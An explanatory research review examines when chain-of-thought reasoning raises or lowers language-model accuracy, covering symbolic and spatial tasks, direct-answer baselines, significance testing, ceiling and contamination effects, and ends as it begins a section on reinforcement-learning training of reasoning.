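Thinking raises accuracy on some questions about three-dimensional objects and lowers it on others. In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave twelve open models two views of objects made from 10 to 15 blocks. Turning thinking on raised accuracy by an average of 13.9 points on questions about how many colours an object had, and by 13.8 points on whether it would fit in a container. But it lowered accuracy on how many blocks the object had. For the two models that had larger thinking budgets, average accuracy on that question fell from 37.4% without thinking to 19.8% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking.

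A model can list colours one by one in words, but to count the blocks it has to work out how the two views fit together. In a sample of the chains of thought, 42 of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer contained visual mistakes. The prompts used with thinking also told the models how to break the task down, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking.

### Symbolic tasks that fail to gain

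Reasoning can lower accuracy on symbolic tasks as well as on judgements that are hard to put into words. In *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), thinking made one model worse at checking whether a string is a palindrome, a task as symbolic as arithmetic. The test used 800 English words and random strings. The scores for Qwen3.6-27B are in percent.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
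|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| One | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| Four | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

With four examples, nearly all the loss in accuracy came from real palindromes. The model recognised 90.75% of them with thinking off and 77.25% with it on, and it rejected almost all the other strings in both modes. The examples showed only questions and answers, so they may have led the model to shorten its reasoning. Larni and colleagues didn't test this, and caution that the two modes differ in more than reasoning.

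Another model, Gemma4-31B, scored about the same with and without reasoning on palindromes and three other tasks on which it was already close to perfect. The models did poorly when they had to copy out the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four examples in the prompt, the best model, which reasoned before answering, got only 6.75% right. The task is entirely symbolic, but it requires counting hundreds or thousands of characters, and a single token often contains several.

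Earlier, in 2024, *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* reported a related weakness in planning. It tested two leading models on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem that involves finding moves to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Chain-of-thought prompts meaningfully improved performance only when the worked examples closely matched the type of problem, and the gains shrank quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The paper found similar failures on variants of three tasks from earlier chain-of-thought papers.

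Wei and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in 2022, when PaLM was less accurate at joining the last letters of the words in a name if the name was longer than those in its examples. These results show reasoning failing to help rather than lowering accuracy, and the models are now old. The results suggest that models of that time were following a demonstrated procedure rather than learning a general one, so reasoning would not necessarily help on a symbolic task.

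### Separating the causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons for these losses. Words may leave out detail that the answer depends on, reasoning may spoil answers that were already right, or the model may reason well and then fail to give its answer in a usable form. The second of these follows from simple arithmetic. If a model gets a share *a* of questions right directly, and reasoning corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, then

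gain = *c*(1 − *a*) − *s* × *a*

Suppose reasoning corrects half of a model's wrong answers and makes 2% of its right ones wrong. This raises accuracy by about 29 points if the model scores 40% without reasoning, but lowers it by about half a point if the model scores 97%.

This could explain small losses near the ceiling, such as those on film reviews or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3 points on faces, but not the large ones. For GPT-4o to fall from 87.5% to 64.4% on artificial grammars, reasoning must have turned at least 26% of its right answers wrong, and more if it corrected any wrong ones. Claude 3 Opus lost 14 points on faces from a direct accuracy of only 44%. The palindrome results don't fit well either, because Qwen3.6-27B lost the most with one example, when its direct accuracy was lowest.

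Problems with the final answer are easier to check. Larni and colleagues could read every answer in the palindrome test, so the answer format didn't cause the loss of accuracy there. The format did cause much of Llama's large drop in accuracy on the apartment task. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 errors that models, nearly all of them small, made on simple text procedures. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result but then wrote a different final answer. Long reasoning can also leave no room for an answer, which happened in 2% of Claude Haiku 5.5's responses.

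The idea that detail gets lost in words is the hardest to confirm. Liu and colleagues' face test seems well suited to testing it, since all the faces fit one description. But they found similar losses in accuracy in an easier version where the descriptions could differ. If missing detail were the only cause, the loss should have been smaller when words were enough to rule out some of the faces. They also found similar losses when they asked only whether two images showed the same person, so mixing up the order of the images doesn't fully explain the result.

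The vehicle test points to a different cause. A licence plate is easy to put into words, and a prompt that told the models to use it removed the loss in accuracy. The false rule about seven-letter strings was also easy to put into words. In both cases, the model settled on a simple rule that didn't fit the examples, which is close to what psychologists think happens when people explain their choices.

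Some studies of images separate seeing from reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) did this by splitting visual puzzles into two stages, which cut the number of errors on one set of abstract drawings from 38 to 27 and the number due to misperception from 32 to 13. In the experiment with blocks, a model trained to count the blocks of each colour named the most common colours correctly only 35.0% of the time from the images, but 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. The model therefore had trouble using what was in the image, and putting that information into words partly fixed this.

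## How the direct answer is obtained

Researchers measure the gain from chain-of-thought prompting against direct answers, which they usually get by asking a model for its answer alone. Many models write out some reasoning anyway, so their direct scores already include part of the benefit and the comparison understates the gain.

Dean Ariel and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University measured how much this matters in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, published in November 2026. They examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four limited what the model could write when answering directly. The researchers behind the other 16 asked for the final answer, showed examples with answers alone, or just posed the question.

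### Asking for an answer and starting it

Ariel and colleagues compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For the requested baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they also wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left room for an answer but hardly any for reasoning.

One problem from MATH-500 shows the difference. Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3, and the question is what number he should multiply 10 by instead. The answer is 3/2. One of the Qwen3 models replied as follows.

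| Condition | Length of reply | What the model wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 218 tokens | Full working, then 3/2 | Correct |
| Requested baseline | 84 tokens | An explanation of reciprocals, then 3/2 | Correct |
| Forced baseline | 12 tokens | 10 × 3/2 | Wrong |

The requested answer is itself a short chain of thought, so comparing against it shows no gain from reasoning. Comparing against the forced answer does show a gain, but the example is a little awkward because the model evidently had the right method, multiplying by 3/2, and its mistake was giving the whole calculation instead of the number.

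The main experiment used 29 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 35 billion parameters each. The team switched off any thinking mode. The models answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard and HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark that supplies Wikipedia passages containing the facts. Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that varied in wording and layout. The team ran HotpotQA last to test their findings from the other three benchmarks, and allowed 64 tokens for its forced answers because some answers are long names.

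### How often models reasoned anyway

The team called a requested answer long if it had more than 16 tokens, and used *w* for the share of a model's requested answers that were long. Another model then read a sample of 2,525 requested answers and judged whether each contained a step towards the answer. It agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. The last column below is the product of the first two, which estimates how many requested answers contained reasoning.

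| Benchmark | Long answers (*w*) | Long answers with reasoning | All answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% | about 27% |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 68% | about 29% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 44% | about 14% |
| HotpotQA | 37% | 20% | about 7% |

Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Almost no short answer contained reasoning. Models also varied widely around the averages, with *w* on GSM8K ranging from 0% to 100%.

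Long requested answers were much more accurate than forced answers to the same questions. On MATH-500, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chains of thought. When the requested answer was short, it was slightly less accurate than the forced one (24.3% against 27.9%). Models were also more likely to write long answers to mathematics problems that were hard for other models, where reasoning should help most.

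Models can still write out their reasoning when their thinking mode is switched off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with thinking off or at its lowest setting and found written reasoning in 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% to open-ended ones. When the prompt told the models to answer "directly without any reasoning", the shares fell to 0.1%, 5% and 62%.

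The open-ended questions all came from GSM8K and MATH, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a question's format from that of its subject. Both seem to matter. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote out reasoning 87% of the time on multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, but only 37% of the time when Lei and colleagues turned the same questions into yes-or-no ones by proposing an answer.

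### Rewording one sentence

If including reasoning in the requested answers makes them more accurate, a prompt that makes a model reason more often should also raise accuracy. Ariel and colleagues tested this by rewriting only the sentence in the prompt that asks for the final answer.

Across four versions of the sentence, the average requested score on GSM8K was 7 to 18 points above the forced score. The measured gain from reasoning could therefore vary by about 11 points depending on that sentence. Requested accuracy rose with *w* in every model whose *w* changed by at least 20 percentage points between versions, while forced accuracy stayed flat.

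The team also tried two more extreme requests. Every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt had no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it forbade any working "under any circumstances". Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six requests, so the forced baseline is at least much more stable.

### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

A simple formula relates the two gains. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, *F* its forced accuracy and *R* its requested accuracy. Suppose long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

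*R* = *w* × *C* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

Subtracting both sides from *C* gives

*C* − *R* = (1 − *w*) × (*C* − *F*)

The gain over the requested baseline is (1 − *w*) times the gain over the forced baseline, where *w* is the share of questions on which the model reasons even when asked for the answer alone. If the model always does this, *w* is 1 and chain-of-thought prompting appears to give no gain, however much reasoning improves the model's answers.

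The team checked this on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, 79% of its requested answers were long. The model gained 16.0 points over its forced answers, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, over its requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9.

They also ran Qwen4-Max on 100 questions from each benchmark. In this table, long answers on HotpotQA are those over 64 tokens, and gains are in percentage points.

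| Benchmark | Long answers | Gain over forced | Predicted gain over requested | Measured gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The formula does well on mathematics. Its success on HotpotQA means little, because HotpotQA has almost no long answers, and in that case the formula predicts that the two gains will be the same.

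Using the formula in reverse to recover the forced gain from a published requested gain is riskier, because dividing by 1 − *w* magnifies any error when *w* is large. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, dividing the interval of 1.5 to 3.9 points by 0.21 gives 7 to 19 points. Most papers also don't report *w*.

### Reversals between models

Because some models reason unprompted much more than others, the choice of baseline can change which of two models seems to gain more from chain-of-thought prompting. Switching from one baseline to the other reversed the order of between 18% and 21% of all model pairs on each of the three main benchmarks. Changing only the prompt template reversed between 4% and 8%. Even among the 314 pairs on MATH-500 whose gains differed by more than 5 points with both baselines, 50 changed order.

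Such reversals can change general conclusions. The team compared models of different sizes within eight series, each a single generation of one model family. On MATH-500, the gain from reasoning rose with size in seven series when measured against requested answers, but in only four when measured against forced answers. More accurate models also gained more from reasoning than less accurate ones with forced answers, but this difference almost disappeared with requested answers.

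The correction removed most of the disagreement on MATH-500, reducing the number of reversed pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406, but on GSM8K it reduced them only from 83 to 48. The 16-token limit seems to be part of the problem on GSM8K, because the number fell to 21 when only answers over 32 tokens were counted as long.

The correction failed on HotpotQA. The median gain over the forced baseline was only 0.7 points, so small differences between baselines reversed the order of 21% of model pairs. Length was also a poor sign of reasoning, because many long answers were just long names or extra text. Raising the limit to 64 tokens didn't help, because it missed 87% of the answers that did contain reasoning.

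Scoring can distort the comparison even more than unrequested reasoning. The prompts asked models to put the final answer in a box, and one larger Qwen model usually left out the box when answering directly. Reasoning appeared to raise its HotpotQA score by 42.8 points when only boxed answers counted, but by 2.9 points when the team also accepted correct answers outside the box.

The better baseline depends on what the comparison is for. A company deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to its prompts needs the requested baseline, because that is how its models would otherwise answer. Researchers measuring how much a model depends on written reasoning need direct answers that contain none.

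### Consequences for the symbolic split

Reasoning in the baseline makes the gains from chain-of-thought prompting look too small. Because such reasoning was most common in mathematics, removing it should widen the gap in gains between symbolic and other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gap between symbolic and language tasks grew from 14.5 points with requested direct answers to 18.2 points with forced ones.

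Removing it could also have revealed a gain on questions without mathematics. No such gain appeared on HotpotQA, where the average gain was 0.9 points over requested answers and −1.3 over forced ones. But HotpotQA is a single benchmark, and it doesn't test recall because the prompt supplies the facts.

Ariel and colleagues' introduction lists the study by Sprague and colleagues among those that let models write as they chose. In their supplement, Ariel and colleagues retest the study's finding about symbolic tasks but leave the finding out of a list of published claims, presumably because the list covers claims about which models benefit, not which tasks. By their definition, the study's direct answers still form a requested baseline, because Sprague's prompts told models to "Only write the answer" and nothing cut the models off.

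Sprague and colleagues checked where in each response the answer began, and changed their prompts to keep direct answers short. On GSM8K, the answer began on average 22 to 37 characters into a direct response, depending on the model, compared with 437 to 1,048 characters into a chain of thought. They list these averages for 18 of their 20 benchmarks. When the prompt had no worked examples, every average for direct answers was below 60 characters, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro's average of 70 on FOLIO.

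The reported averages could include a few reasoned answers, but not many. If 5% of a model's answers on GSM8K had come after 600 characters of reasoning and the rest had begun at character 28, the average starting position would have been about 57, well above any of the reported figures. Even if 5% of the direct answers had contained reasoning, correcting for it would raise the average gain on mathematics only from 27.6 to about 29 points. The large gains in the 20-benchmark comparison are therefore probably close to what forced answers would have shown.

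In the early few-shot results of Wei and colleagues, the direct answers probably also contain little reasoning, because examples that show only answers discourage a model from writing out steps. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before their request on GSM8K, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. They tested newer models, but models from 2022 had less training in writing out steps and were less likely to do so unprompted.

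The risk is greater when someone repeats the comparison on a newer model without checking the direct answers. Chain-of-thought prompting improved Qwen4-Max's score over its requested direct answers by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on HotpotQA, which would suggest that the advantage for mathematics had disappeared. The gains over its forced direct answers were 6.1 and 2.0 points. With 100 questions per benchmark, differences of a point or two could be chance, but the requested baseline clearly hides much of the benefit on mathematics.

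The same bias can't explain the recall gains that Calderon and colleagues found, because unrequested reasoning would have made those gains look smaller. A more serious concern with the recall results is that a model may answer unusually badly with its thinking mode off. Gekhman and colleagues addressed this by comparing reasoning with filler in the same mode.

### Whether forcing an answer disturbs the model

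A forced baseline may instead make the gain from reasoning look too large, if the model answers badly because someone else has started its reply.

Lei and colleagues found signs of this when they began replies with "The answer is" and the opening of a box. They compared this method with turning thinking off, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. These are average accuracies, in percent.

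| Question type | Thinking off | Answer started for the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 74.7 | −9.2 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 59.9 | −17.8 |
| Open-ended | 83.8 | 32.8 | −51.0 |

Losing the chance to reason probably explains most of the drop on open-ended questions. It can't explain much of the drop on yes-or-no questions, because models had rarely reasoned on those. Forced answers to yes-or-no questions were also about 9 points less accurate than those given under the strict instruction, which had almost eliminated reasoning.

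Some of this loss may come from scoring. The team marked only the first box, which models sometimes left empty or unclosed, and ignored any later correction. Whatever its cause, an artificial loss of 9 points is far larger than the gain of about 1 point that Sprague and colleagues found on commonsense questions. Forcing answers on such questions could therefore make reasoning appear to help when it doesn't.

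The results of Ariel and colleagues are more reassuring for mathematics. In the median model, forced answers were about as accurate as short requested answers to the same questions on MATH-500, and 3.4 points more accurate on GSM8K. If forcing generally lowered accuracy, the forced answers should have been less accurate.

The choice of baseline can still strongly affect an individual model's score. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the team started the answer for it, although only 4% of the answers it gave when asked were long. Accepting answers in the wrong format didn't remove the difference, and the team don't explain it. Without this model, switching baselines still reversed about 18% of pairs on both mathematics benchmarks. The team concluded that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning.

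### Models that always reason

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models. Researchers can still ask such a model for the answer alone or, where the developer allows it, write the start of the answer themselves, as Greenblatt did with Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model, as Liu and colleagues did with o1-preview, is less reliable.

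Ariel and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they obtained direct answers and what share of them were long. This takes little work, because on mathematics a count from 50 questions per model matched the full results almost perfectly. But a reasoning model may hide its chain of thought and show only a brief answer, so the length of the visible text is not enough to establish that an answer was direct. With Qwen4-Max, the team also checked that the provider had not billed them for any reasoning tokens.

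## Exceptions to the split, and the effect of question format

Even with a sound direct-answer baseline, the measured gain from reasoning depends on the choice of benchmarks and their question format. Sprague and colleagues found average gains of 4.2 points or less on knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense, but these averages include a few benchmarks on which reasoning clearly helped. Most of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so a model only has to recognise the right answer, which may hide gains in recall.

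### Which gains were larger than chance

The three categories contain 13 benchmarks, which makes 182 comparisons across 14 models. Sprague and colleagues tested each comparison with paired bootstrapping, which redraws the benchmark's questions at random many times and checks how often the gain persists. This gives a p-value, roughly the probability of seeing such a gain by luck if reasoning made no difference.

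At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about nine of the 182 comparisons would pass by chance. The team therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Fifty-nine comparisons still passed the corrected threshold of 0.05/182, or about 0.00027, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%.

| Benchmarks | Comparisons | Significant gains |
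|---|---|---|
| MMLU and MMLU Pro | 28 | 26 |
| StrategyQA | 14 | 10 |
| MuSR | 14 | 6 |
| The other nine | 126 | 17 |

Such a strict threshold misses small gains. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and reasoning changes whether the model is right on 200 of them, the standard error of the gain is about 1.4 points. A gain then has to reach about 5 points to pass the corrected threshold, compared with 2 or 3 points for the usual one. The average gain on commonsense was 0.9 points. The 123 comparisons that didn't pass therefore rule out large gains, but not small ones.

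### StrategyQA, MuSR and MuSiQue

Sprague and colleagues offer an explanation for each exception. They attribute the gains on MMLU and MMLU Pro to mathematical questions, based on the equals-sign test, though the test supports this more strongly for MMLU Pro. StrategyQA's creators designed it to reward methods that break a question into steps, so the team considered a gain there unsurprising. MuSR, which includes murder mysteries, also requires several steps of reasoning in ordinary language.

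The replies about StrategyQA and MuSR explain the gains but don't support the split between symbolic and other tasks. Working out whether a pear would sink in water takes several steps, but the steps are hardly mathematical or formal. If reasoning helps because the question has several steps, that supports the view that dependent steps matter, whether or not they are symbolic. The same problem arises in the team's review of published papers, where one of the ten largest unexpected gains was on legal arguments about civil procedure. The team answered that this task requires substantial reasoning, but their claim was specifically about symbolic reasoning.

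MuSiQue is a problem for the view that the number of reasoning steps determines how much chain-of-thought prompting helps. Its questions require combining several facts and giving a short answer in the model's own words. GPT-4o graded the answers because a correct one can be worded in many ways. Chain-of-thought prompting brought no overall improvement, but if that view were right, MuSiQue should have benefited at least as much as StrategyQA.

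MuSiQue and HotpotQA provide passages containing the facts needed to answer, and Ariel and colleagues found almost no gain on HotpotQA either. StrategyQA, in its usual form, requires the model to recall the facts. Part of the gain on StrategyQA may therefore come from better recall, which would fit the 2026 results on simple facts. MuSR doesn't fit this explanation, because its stories contain the clues, although the model still has to judge what they imply. These benchmarks differ in too many other ways to establish whether recall explains the difference in gains.

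### Fifteen benchmarks and seven newer models

*When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with reasoning on 15 benchmarks, using seven open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. The direct prompt told the models not to reason, and the answers averaged only 3 to 7 tokens, so the direct scores probably reflect little reasoning. The table gives the gains from reasoning, in percentage points, on six of the benchmarks. SIQA contains questions about everyday social situations.

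| Model | StrategyQA | MuSR | SIQA | LSAT | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.0 | −1.6 | +0.2 | −1.9 | −9.2 | +65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.2 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −9.2 | +67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +6.4 | −2.1 | +1.1 | −3.7 | −9.6 | +66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −5.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −3.8 | +8.7 | +56.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | +6.4 | +4.5 | +5.1 | +16.4 | +9.8 | +63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | +5.3 | +1.6 | +8.5 | +11.7 | +19.2 | +69.7 |
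| Qwen3.5 35B | −11.7 | +5.4 | +2.6 | +13.8 | +14.7 | +50.8 |

The split still holds for the size of the gains. Every model gained at least 50 points on GSM8K, and none gained as much as 20 on any of the other five benchmarks shown. But several gains on LSAT and GPQA are far too large to dismiss, and the effect often changes sign from one model to the next. Only the last three models gained on LSAT. They also write much longer chains of thought, averaging between 643 and 1,703 tokens, compared with 252 to 330 for the other four.

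StrategyQA and MuSR, the two exceptions that the earlier team acknowledged, differ here in which models gain from reasoning. On StrategyQA, all five models that scored below 65% when answering directly gained accuracy, and both models that scored about 74% lost accuracy. On MuSR, the only clear gains went to the two models that scored highest with reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the strongest models of 2024, had also gained mostly on MuSR. Perhaps a model has to be fairly capable before it can reason through a long story, whereas a capable model may already have the knowledge that StrategyQA requires.

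However, Qwen3.5 35B's loss of nearly 12 points is suspiciously large. Its chains of thought on these yes-or-no questions averaged over 2,500 tokens, and Xia and colleagues counted as wrong any answer their software couldn't read, so some of the loss may come from the form of the answers.

The team concluded that the value of reasoning depends on both the model and the task. To look for a way to predict it, they let each model begin an ordinary reply and measured its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probabilities over many next tokens and low when it puts most of the probability on one. Reasoning usually helped more where entropy tended to fall over the first 64 tokens.

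Sprague and colleagues, by contrast, had found no feature that predicted gains outside mathematics. But the system works poorly on StrategyQA. One version samples 50 questions from a benchmark and chooses one method for the whole set. For Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, it chose direct answers to StrategyQA in all eight trials, although reasoning would have added 3 to 6 points. Another version chooses separately for each question. On the four models the team analysed in detail, it used 27% to 46% fewer tokens than reasoning on every question, but scored 0.8 to 3.9 points lower. The paper also reports higher scores, but those come from using the correct answers to choose between a direct and a reasoned reply, which nobody could do in practice.

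### Legal reasoning

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing legal work than the LSAT, which is an admission test. It uses 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading. Legal experts recorded about 43 details for each decision, such as dates, amounts and the rules that applied. Given a description of the case, a model had to work out who was liable. The model's main score was the share of the recorded details that its reasoning matched.

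The team then added steps for the models to follow in order: how the inside information arose, who knew it, who traded, what they gained, which law applied and what the penalty should be. This raised the scores of 13 of the 19 models and lowered those of the other six. The changes ranged from a gain of 7.2 points for a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B to a loss of 10.2 points for QwQ-32B.

The basic prompt also asked for "a complete chain of reasoning", so every model reasoned in both conditions. These results therefore show only whether an expert's outline helped, not how much the models gained from chain-of-thought prompting. The score also favours the outline, since a model that follows its headings will tend to mention more of the details that the experts recorded. Even so, six models did worse with it. When Yu and colleagues let the models write their own outline, the reasoning was generally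 better than with the experts' version.

A proper test of legal or medical reasoning would ask for only the answer in one condition and allow reasoning in the other. Neither the 20 benchmarks of 2024 nor the 15 of 2026 include a separate medical benchmark. MMLU has medical subjects, but they are a small part of it, so its overall gain is weak evidence about them.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

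Of the 13 benchmarks in the significance tests, 11 give the model a fixed set of answers to choose from. Sprague and colleagues concluded that this made little difference to their results, because reasoning helped no more on the other two, MuSiQue and BiGGen Bench.

BiGGen Bench is a weak test of this. It requires long free-form replies, which another model scores from 1 to 5, and the team counted how many scored at least 4. Because a long reply can contain reasoning anyway, in one condition they had the model write a plan first and showed the scoring model only the reply. The improvement was mild, although some of the questions were mathematical. This compares reasoning with a plan to reasoning without one, and the team suggested that planning in advance might not be enough. MuSiQue has short answers, but its passages supply the facts, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Neither benchmark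 has the same questions in both formats.

Multiple choice can shrink a gain in two ways. The simpler one is guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest, its score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

If reasoning raises *k*, the share of questions the model can work out, the score rises by only (1 − 1/*m*) times as much, where *m* is the number of options. A 10-point rise in *k* adds 7.5 points to the score with four options and 5 points on yes-or-no questions. By this estimate, Llama 3.1 8B's 7-point gain on StrategyQA would mean that it could work out about another 14% of the questions. The correction is rough because models rarely guess blindly.

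The other way matters more for recall. A model may recognise an answer that it can't produce, as Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions. Suppose it recognises 95% of a set of facts with or without reasoning, but can produce only 60% of them directly and 80% after reasoning. When it has to produce the answers, reasoning adds 20 points. When it chooses from four options, it only has to recognise the answer, so it scores about 96% both times and the gain is zero.

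The small gains on knowledge benchmarks therefore plausibly understate the gains in recall. This is an inference from two separate findings, that answer options help with reversed questions and that reasoning helps models produce facts. The large gains in recall came from newer models and different questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to format. The inference applies mainly to benchmarks of factual knowledge. SIQA's questions are about what someone would probably feel or do next, and removing the options wouldn't make them tests of recall.

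Answer options could also make reasoning more useful, because a model can rule them out one by one. Calderon and colleagues give an example about the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. One multiple-choice question asks who the bassist was and offers Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. A model that remembers Grant and Kerr as members of Friends Again can eliminate both without knowing anything about Paterson. In the reversed version, which asks for the band's name, one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which the question mentions. Reasoning might therefore help a model use clues in the options, even if it did not help it recall facts.

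To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to test the same facts in both formats, with and without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues' benchmark allows this. Each of the four questions that test whether a model knows a fact also has a multiple-choice version, with wrong options of the same type and theme as the right one. The models answered every version with and without reasoning. The order of the options changed each time, so a preference for one letter couldn't raise a model's score. In their main analysis, the researchers used the multiple-choice answers to study reversed questions.

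If multiple choice hides gains in recall, reasoning should help more when models produce the answer than when they choose it, even after a correction for guessing. The difference should be clearest on facts that a model recognises but can't produce without reasoning. With reasoning, it should produce many of these, while its multiple-choice score stays about the same. If the corrected gains are equal, multiple choice isn't hiding gains in recall, and the small gains on knowledge benchmarks need another explanation.

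Researchers running such a test would need to check the direct answers for reasoning, because models with thinking off may still write it out on open-ended questions, as Lei and colleagues found with mathematical ones. This would make the gain from chain-of-thought on open-ended questions look too small.

### Ceilings and memorised answers

A model that already gets 95% of a benchmark right can gain at most 5 points from reasoning. In tests by Xia and colleagues on the arithmetic benchmark MultiArith, reasoning raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 24.5% to 97.7%, a gain of 73 points. Qwen3.5 35B scored 95.3% without reasoning and 98.7% with it, a gain of only 3.3 points. Someone who saw only the Qwen result might conclude that reasoning hardly matters for arithmetic.

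Several of the benchmarks with small gains also left little room for improvement. Qwen3.5 35B scored 94.9% on the easier ARC science questions (ARC Easy) when it answered directly, and 95.0% with reasoning. The room for improvement was almost the same on MultiArith, but reasoning removed about 70% of the model's errors there and only 3% on ARC Easy. Some of the remaining ARC errors may be faults in the answer key, which reasoning could not fix.

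A simple way to compare benchmarks with different room for improvement is to divide the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by the share of questions the model got wrong when answering directly. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | Direct accuracy | Gain | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.9 | +67.8 | 80% |
| ARC Challenge | 81.1 | +5.5 | 29% |
| StrategyQA | 62.6 | +7.2 | 19% |
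| CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | +0.6 | 2% |

The adjustment makes the gain on ARC Challenge look much larger, because 5.5 points removed more than a quarter of the errors. It makes no such difference for CommonsenseQA, where the model had plenty of room to improve but barely did. Ceiling effects therefore explain some of the small gains outside mathematics, but a large difference remains between GSM8K and the other benchmarks.

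Contamination, in which a model has memorised answers from its training data, also limits the gain a benchmark can show. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the answers and gives those correctly with or without reasoning, the measured gain is (1 − *m*) times the gain on questions it hasn't seen. For example, a gain of 15 points on unseen questions shrinks to 7.5 if the model has memorised half the benchmark.

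Contamination is hard to detect from scores alone, as the GPQA results show. Llama 3.1 8B got 36% of the questions right when it answered directly and 27% with reasoning, while guessing would give 25%. If the model can't work out the answers, its higher direct score may come from memorising some of them or from favouring an option letter that happens to be right more often. The score with reasoning could also be too low, because the model's chains averaged about 1,000 tokens with a limit of 2,048, and some may have ended before reaching an answer.

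Researchers sometimes look for overlap between a benchmark and the training data instead. Yu and colleagues compared the insider-trading decisions in their benchmark with the legal texts used to train Lawyer LLaMA, a Chinese legal model. They found almost no similarity and concluded that the benchmark was free of contamination. But they tested 19 models, and this check covers only the legal training data of one. The decisions date from 2005 to 2024 and come from official Chinese sources, so other developers could easily have included them in their training data. Cases decided after a model's training data ends would make a much safer test.

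## Whether prompted and trained reasoning behave alike

Sprague and colleagues tested prompted reasoning, whereas Calderon and colleagues found large gains in recall mainly in models trained to reason. Each finding could therefore be right about a different kind of reasoning.

Chain of thought may help mainly on symbolic tasks because written reasoning suits mathematics better than other work in any model, or because models reason well mainly about what developers have trained them to reason about.

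### How reinforcement learning trains reasoning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters based on how well its own output scores. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 was trained this way after being fine-tuned on written reasoning.

The usual method needs questions with answers that a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each question, writing a chain of thought and then an answer. The program gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a simple version of a common method called GRPO, the software then compares each reward with the average for that question:

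*A*ₖ = *r*ₖ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*

Here *r*ₖ is the reward for attempt *k*, *n* is the number of attempts, and *A*ₖ is the attempt's advantage. Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts, including those in the chain of thought, slightly more probable, and makes the tokens in the wrong attempts slightly less probable, again including the chain of thought.

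Training grades only the final answer, not the reasoning. If chains that double-check a sum lead to right answers more often, the model will gradually double-check more sums. If all eight attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

### Why the training is mostly mathematics and code

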